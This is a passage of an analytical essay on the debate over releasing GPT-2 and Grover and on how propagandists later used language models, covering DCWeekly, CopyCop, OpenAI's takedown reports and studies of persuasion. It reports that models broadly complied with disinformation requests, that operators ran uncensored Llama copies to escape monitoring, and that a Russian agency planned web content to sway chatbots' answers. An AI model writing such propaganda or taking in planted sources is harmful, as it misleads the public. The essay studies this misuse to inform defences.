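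Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient, made a broader case for openness in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deception loses most of its power over people who expect it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas the spread of Photoshop had made everyone suspicious. Zelikman answered that people mostly use pictures to back up what they say in words. If they stop trusting written words online, they have much less left to rely on, and he expected remedies such as verifying every user's identity to take away some of what makes the internet valuable.

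In practice, the two writers held similar positions. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date, and Zelikman thought it sensible to share the model with some non-profit institutions under contract. They disagreed over whether the general public should ever get the weights. Zelikman himself expected a copy to appear online within a few months.

### The copy made at Brown

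In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no previous experience of language modelling. They took Grover's published code, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's and left most of the settings alone. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they rebuilt it by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Google provided the computing, worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The finished model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most test collections.

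The students then put their model online. They argued that many other people could do the same, and cited the Grover paper for the claim that large language models are the best way to counter machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's secrecy was slowing research on countermeasures more than it was slowing replication.

Supporters of release could point out that two beginners had ended OpenAI's precaution after six months. But the beginners had Grover's code, in which much of the engineering was already done. Zellers had defended releasing Grover partly by arguing that such models were easy to replicate, and the release made them easier to replicate. Supporters of withholding could add that restraint had worked for a while, since OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups with copies of GPT-2 and, as of its August announcement, nobody had published one at full size.

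Not everyone who tried to copy GPT-2 succeeded. The developer of another 1.5-billion-parameter copy reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that it matched GPT-2 in most technical details but performed "significantly worse". So a propagandist with $50,000 could have ended up with a poor model.

The students' dataset, OpenWebText, outlasted their model. In Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan called the dataset "a de facto industry standard". Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left such scientific benefits out of their framework, but noted that these benefits could outweigh a loss of security.

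### Who should decide

The EFF had criticised OpenAI for acting unilaterally, and Zellers conceded that his team had also made its rules "in a completely unilateral way". Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and the next group to build a larger generator might choose different rules. He wanted the field to agree on norms that would encourage full reproducibility and discourage people from publishing attacks before defences existed. Under his proposal, which he called an imperfect sketch, researchers would upload a potentially dangerous paper to a public repository with the code of a smaller model. Others would study it, and reviewers could then vote on whether to release the trained weights.

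One difficulty is that a small model may reveal little about a large one. In the Cornell ratings, the credibility of GPT-2's text rose significantly between the 355-million-parameter version and the largest. Another is that reviewers are also researchers, and as Shevlane observes, secrecy is often not in researchers' interests. Other fields have involved outsiders in decisions about publication. In 2011 an American federal board advised against publishing two papers on how to make H5N1 influenza spread more easily between mammals, and the government backed the board. No government took a similar role in the release of GPT-2 or Grover.

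AI conferences later adopted a version of peer control. Reviewers can flag a paper that raises ethical problems, and specialists in AI ethics and governance then assess it. But a conference controls only what it publishes, and Grover-Mega's weights were online almost three months before NeurIPS met. Such a review could have come too late to prevent their release.

### Release in 2026

With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights, let customers use the model through an interface and monitored what they did with it. OpenAI and its main American competitors still offer their strongest models this way. Competition, as well as safety, affects these decisions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an email that had come to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. In the text he quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to his board in October 2022 that the company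 release a small model that people could run at home, partly because this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models".

Zellers's premise that the models are too weak to do much harm no longer holds, since readers found GPT-3's propaganda almost as persuasive as the human-written originals. States can still train their own models, but a leading one costs far more than Grover's $35,000. Shevlane cites an estimate of about $5 million for GPT-3. Smaller groups have less need to train models, because they can now download capable ones. Defenders still need text from the generators they want to detect, but they can usually get it through a company's interface, without the weights.

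## What propagandists did with language models

Zellers and colleagues expected propagandists to train their own text generators and use them to produce articles at scale while controlling the message. Their rating study also suggested that readers would trust the articles. Little of this was visible for several years. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, and the best-documented case of a propaganda outlet switching to a language model dates from September 2023, more than four years after the Grover paper.

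Propagandists were already reaching large audiences without language models. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the American election of 2016, had a team of 400 people. At its height it published almost 1,000 items a week, including blogs, memes and comments. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this material reached 126 million people on Facebook. A language model could have cut the agency's wage bill.

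### DCWeekly before and after

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news outlet, with a professional layout, invented journalists and a constant supply of new stories. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, about 650 a week, in *Generative propaganda* (2025).

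Until 20 September the site copied its stories word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Often it only replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, now mainly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article included a stray line crediting OpenAI's GPT-3, though the exact version is uncertain because language models don't reliably identify themselves. Other stray notes showed that the operators had told the model to take a cynical tone about NATO and the American government and to slant stories towards Republicans. The model had also scored source stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose among them.

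DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after it switched from copying stories to rewriting them with a language model. Wack and colleagues left two slow months just before the switch out of their baseline, since including them would have made the rise look bigger. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time. Writing may not have been the bottleneck either, since copying a story is even less work than having a model rewrite it. The larger gain was probably a wider choice of sources. When the operators copied stories, they could use only outlets that already had the slant they wanted, whereas a model could translate a Russian report or add cynicism to a mainstream one.

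The study also reports that the articles became more varied. The researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that describes each article as a mixture of topics (28 in the main analysis), and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores 0, and the score rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The score measures the mix of topics within each article, not the number of topics the site covers, so a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score 0. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site covered a broader range of topics.

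In a second test, the researchers found that the site published more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after they allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have intended this increase, or it may have resulted from copying Fox News.

Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans to see whether quality had declined, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims well above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. With only ten articles from each period, the survey could have missed a modest decline, but a large one seems unlikely.

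In some ways DCWeekly was what Grover's developers had imagined. It published machine-written articles that followed a chosen line, under false bylines. But Grover contradicted itself because it had to invent a whole story from a headline. DCWeekly's model started from a finished story and kept its facts, so it had far less opportunity to make mistakes.

The site's most damaging stories were more than a dozen complete fictions that it helped to spread alongside its rewritten news. The fictions were largely about Ukrainian corruption. Wack and colleagues describe them as carefully crafted, and think the rewritten news served mainly to make the site look genuine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated the fiction that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. A detector of machine writing might have flagged the rewritten news, and so cast doubt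 on the site, without showing that the yacht story was false.

### Propaganda written to order

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* describes an experiment closer to Grover's task. Researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that journalists or other researchers had traced to Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing each article's main claim, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new versions. In December 2021 they tested the results on 8,221 Americans. GPT-3's articles were almost as persuasive as the originals.

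With a little human help, the machine-written articles were about as persuasive as the originals. Two of the 18 failed to make the intended claim, and once the researchers discarded these, agreement rose from 43.5 to 45.6 per cent, no longer significantly below the originals' 47.4. Clearer prompts in fluent English raised it to 46.4 per cent. With the better prompts and only the most persuasive of the three versions on each topic, it reached 52.7 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best versions using the same survey answers they then averaged, whereas a propagandist would have to guess which version would work.

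The experiment supports the forecast that machine-written propaganda could persuade readers, but the forecast about trust is harder to assess. Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy as the originals, but only 38.7 per cent found the originals trustworthy. The researchers also gave people the articles and questioned them straight afterwards, whereas a real propagandist has to get people to open the article and needs the effect to last.

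### Where the models came from

Zellers had expected serious adversaries to train models larger than Grover, but DCWeekly's operators apparently used a commercial model. The security company Recorded Future connected DCWeekly and John Mark Dougan, a former American sheriff's deputy who had fled to Russia, to a wider network of fake news sites that it named CopyCop. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the company reported that the network had added at least 200 sites that year, had stopped relying on Western AI companies, and was running uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model whose weights Meta had published.

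CopyCop therefore got its own model without training one from scratch. It looks like the sort of group Shevlane and Dafoe worried about in 2020, one that could use a published model but probably could not build an equivalent.

In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's devices. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“*, an investigation for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, that the files include a simulation of a program Dougan had developed to spread disinformation articles in bulk using AI. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that a Russian think tank financed his activity. In 2022 and 2023 an associate, whom earlier reports had placed in Russian military intelligence, regularly sent him proof of payment for running the fake sites.

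Little of the money seems to have gone to Dougan. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, an account of the same files, found that he had received almost nothing for his work and that by 2026 he was complaining about his earnings. Zellers had expected human labour to be the main expense of machine propaganda, but at least in this case it was cheap.

Companies that host models can train them to refuse such work, but this used to be a weak obstacle. Williams and colleagues gave 13 models 2,200 requests for disinformation about British politics, including news articles and the social media accounts, posts and replies to promote them. Most of the models broadly complied, and the few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections. The newest model tested dated from April 2024, so current ones may behave differently. A host can also monitor how customers use its model and close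 the accounts of those who misuse it. Meta cannot do this to someone running a downloaded copy of Llama.

### Output and audience

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it closes. Operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The model often does only a small part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting it, but of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from its website, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people.

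The posts generally got few views, though the operation's Telegram channels had about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category three on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. Few of the operations OpenAI has found rate above two.

Two operations that the company disclosed in October 2026 rated much higher. One, a Russian operation that received a five, was behind the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank with an invented leader named Mia Clark. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the centre's real employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians and seem to have produced most of its content. The group also spread fake audio clips. In one, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said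 the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

This was OpenAI's highest rating so far, but it is weak evidence that machine-written news is powerful. The operators appear to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Bogus Bylines", was closer to Grover's scenario and received a four. Its operators used AI to create at least seven fake journalists and pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen real outlets, most of them small or medium-sized. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, but OpenAI found that operations aimed at established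 outlets seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. The Grover paper had assumed that the propagandist would publish the articles, whereas these operators persuaded legitimate editors to publish them.

The ratings measure how far material spread, not how many people believed it. OpenAI also sees only what people do with its own models, so an operation like CopyCop can disappear from such reports while still active, once it runs its own copy of Llama.

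A fake news site can publish plenty of articles and still fail to find an audience. CyberScoop's *Russian AI-generated propaganda struggles to find an audience* describes Election Watch, a site that the Russian operation Doppelganger set up in 2023 and apparently filled with AI-written articles critical of President Biden. Analysts at Recorded Future found that posts promoting the articles got at most a handful of views each, and called the reach of the AI-generated content "negligible".

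The other motive in the Grover paper was advertising. Growth in output is easier to measure here, though the figures below don't show how many people read the articles. Hanley and Durumeric, whom Williams and colleagues cite, estimated that the number of machine-written articles rose by 57.3 per cent on mainstream news sites between January 2022 and May 2023, and by 474 per cent on disinformation sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 49 largely AI-written sites by May 2023 and 1,271 two years later.

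Advertisers pay for an audience, though, so the owners have to find one. The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026) reports on an investigation by the research group CheckFirst and journalists from seven countries. The sites earned money through three advertising platforms with links to Russia, and their operators used fake social media accounts to attract visitors. The total covers disinformation sites in general, whether written by people or machines. Cheap text lowers one of their costs, but they still need visitors.

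### Was writing ever the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that the internet already held far more misinformation than people consumed, and that a small minority of very active users accounted for most of the consumption. Demand limited consumption, so adding more misinformation would change little. They also doubted that better writing would make much difference, since people who wanted to mislead others could already produce convincing material and often did well with crude material.

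For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined AI-made political content from that year's elections around the world. Half of it had no deceptive purpose, and they judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI. The content was mostly images, audio and video, so it is only indirect evidence about news articles.

The cases above mostly fit the sceptics' account. Election Watch published articles but had no readers. Storm-1516, the operation Dougan worked in, also used a network of influencers, whom Hock credits with the significant reach it achieved in some cases. The Internet Research Agency had reached its audience before language models could write a usable article.

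But DCWeekly shows that machine-written text can be useful even if few people read it. Its rewritten news only had to look convincing to someone who arrived for the yacht story. After the BBC exposed the site, the operators quickly put up several similar sites posing as newspapers from other American cities. An automatic supply of articles makes a fake outlet easier to replace, which weakens a defence that Grover's developers had relied on, in which platforms block known offenders and train detectors on their stories. The sceptics are probably right about how much people read, while underestimating how much machine-written text helps an operation survive.

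### Comments, conversations and chatbots as readers

Propagandists now use language models to write fake comments, which Grover's threat model left out. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments and images blaming new data centres for higher household electricity bills. Zelikman had pointed out in the dispute over GPT-2 that a language model can word every comment differently.

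In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether paraphrasing repeated messages makes them more persuasive. They took repeated posts from two real campaigns, about supposed fraud in the American election of 2020 and a supposed plot behind the Covid-19 pandemic, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. They showed 1,200 people identical posts, paraphrased posts or control posts. Compared with the control group, people who read the paraphrases thought that more of the public agreed with the false story, while identical posts had no significant effect. But the difference between paraphrased and identical posts was not significant, and neither kind made people in general significantly more likely to believe the claims. Paraphrasing had a clearer advantage in concealment, because AI-text detectors mostly failed to recognise the paraphrases.

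Conversation has turned out to be far more persuasive than articles. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A chatbot can answer the objections of the person it is talking to, while an article makes the same case to everyone. Zellers and colleagues had named dialogue as a threat for others to study, and it now looks more serious than the fake news articles they studied.

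How much a chatbot changes political opinions depends heavily on its approach. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, which may explain part of the gap. The result presents a problem for propagandists, because the more effective approach requires people who are willing to argue about politics with a machine.

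Large-scale covert persuasion would also require influence over a chatbot that many people already use. At least one Russian contractor has planned to gain that influence by publishing material for chatbots to find. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, which is under Western sanctions for its part in Kremlin disinformation. The documents describe plans for news sites, false think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia, meant to influence search engines and AI chatbots' answers. The plan for Germany alone called for about 200,000 web pages.

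A network of that size would need the cheap text that language models provide, and it could serve its purpose with almost no human visitors. However, the documents are better evidence of ambition than of success. Bloomberg found that the agency had built at least three of the imitation Wikipedias and that the company hosting them later blocked them.
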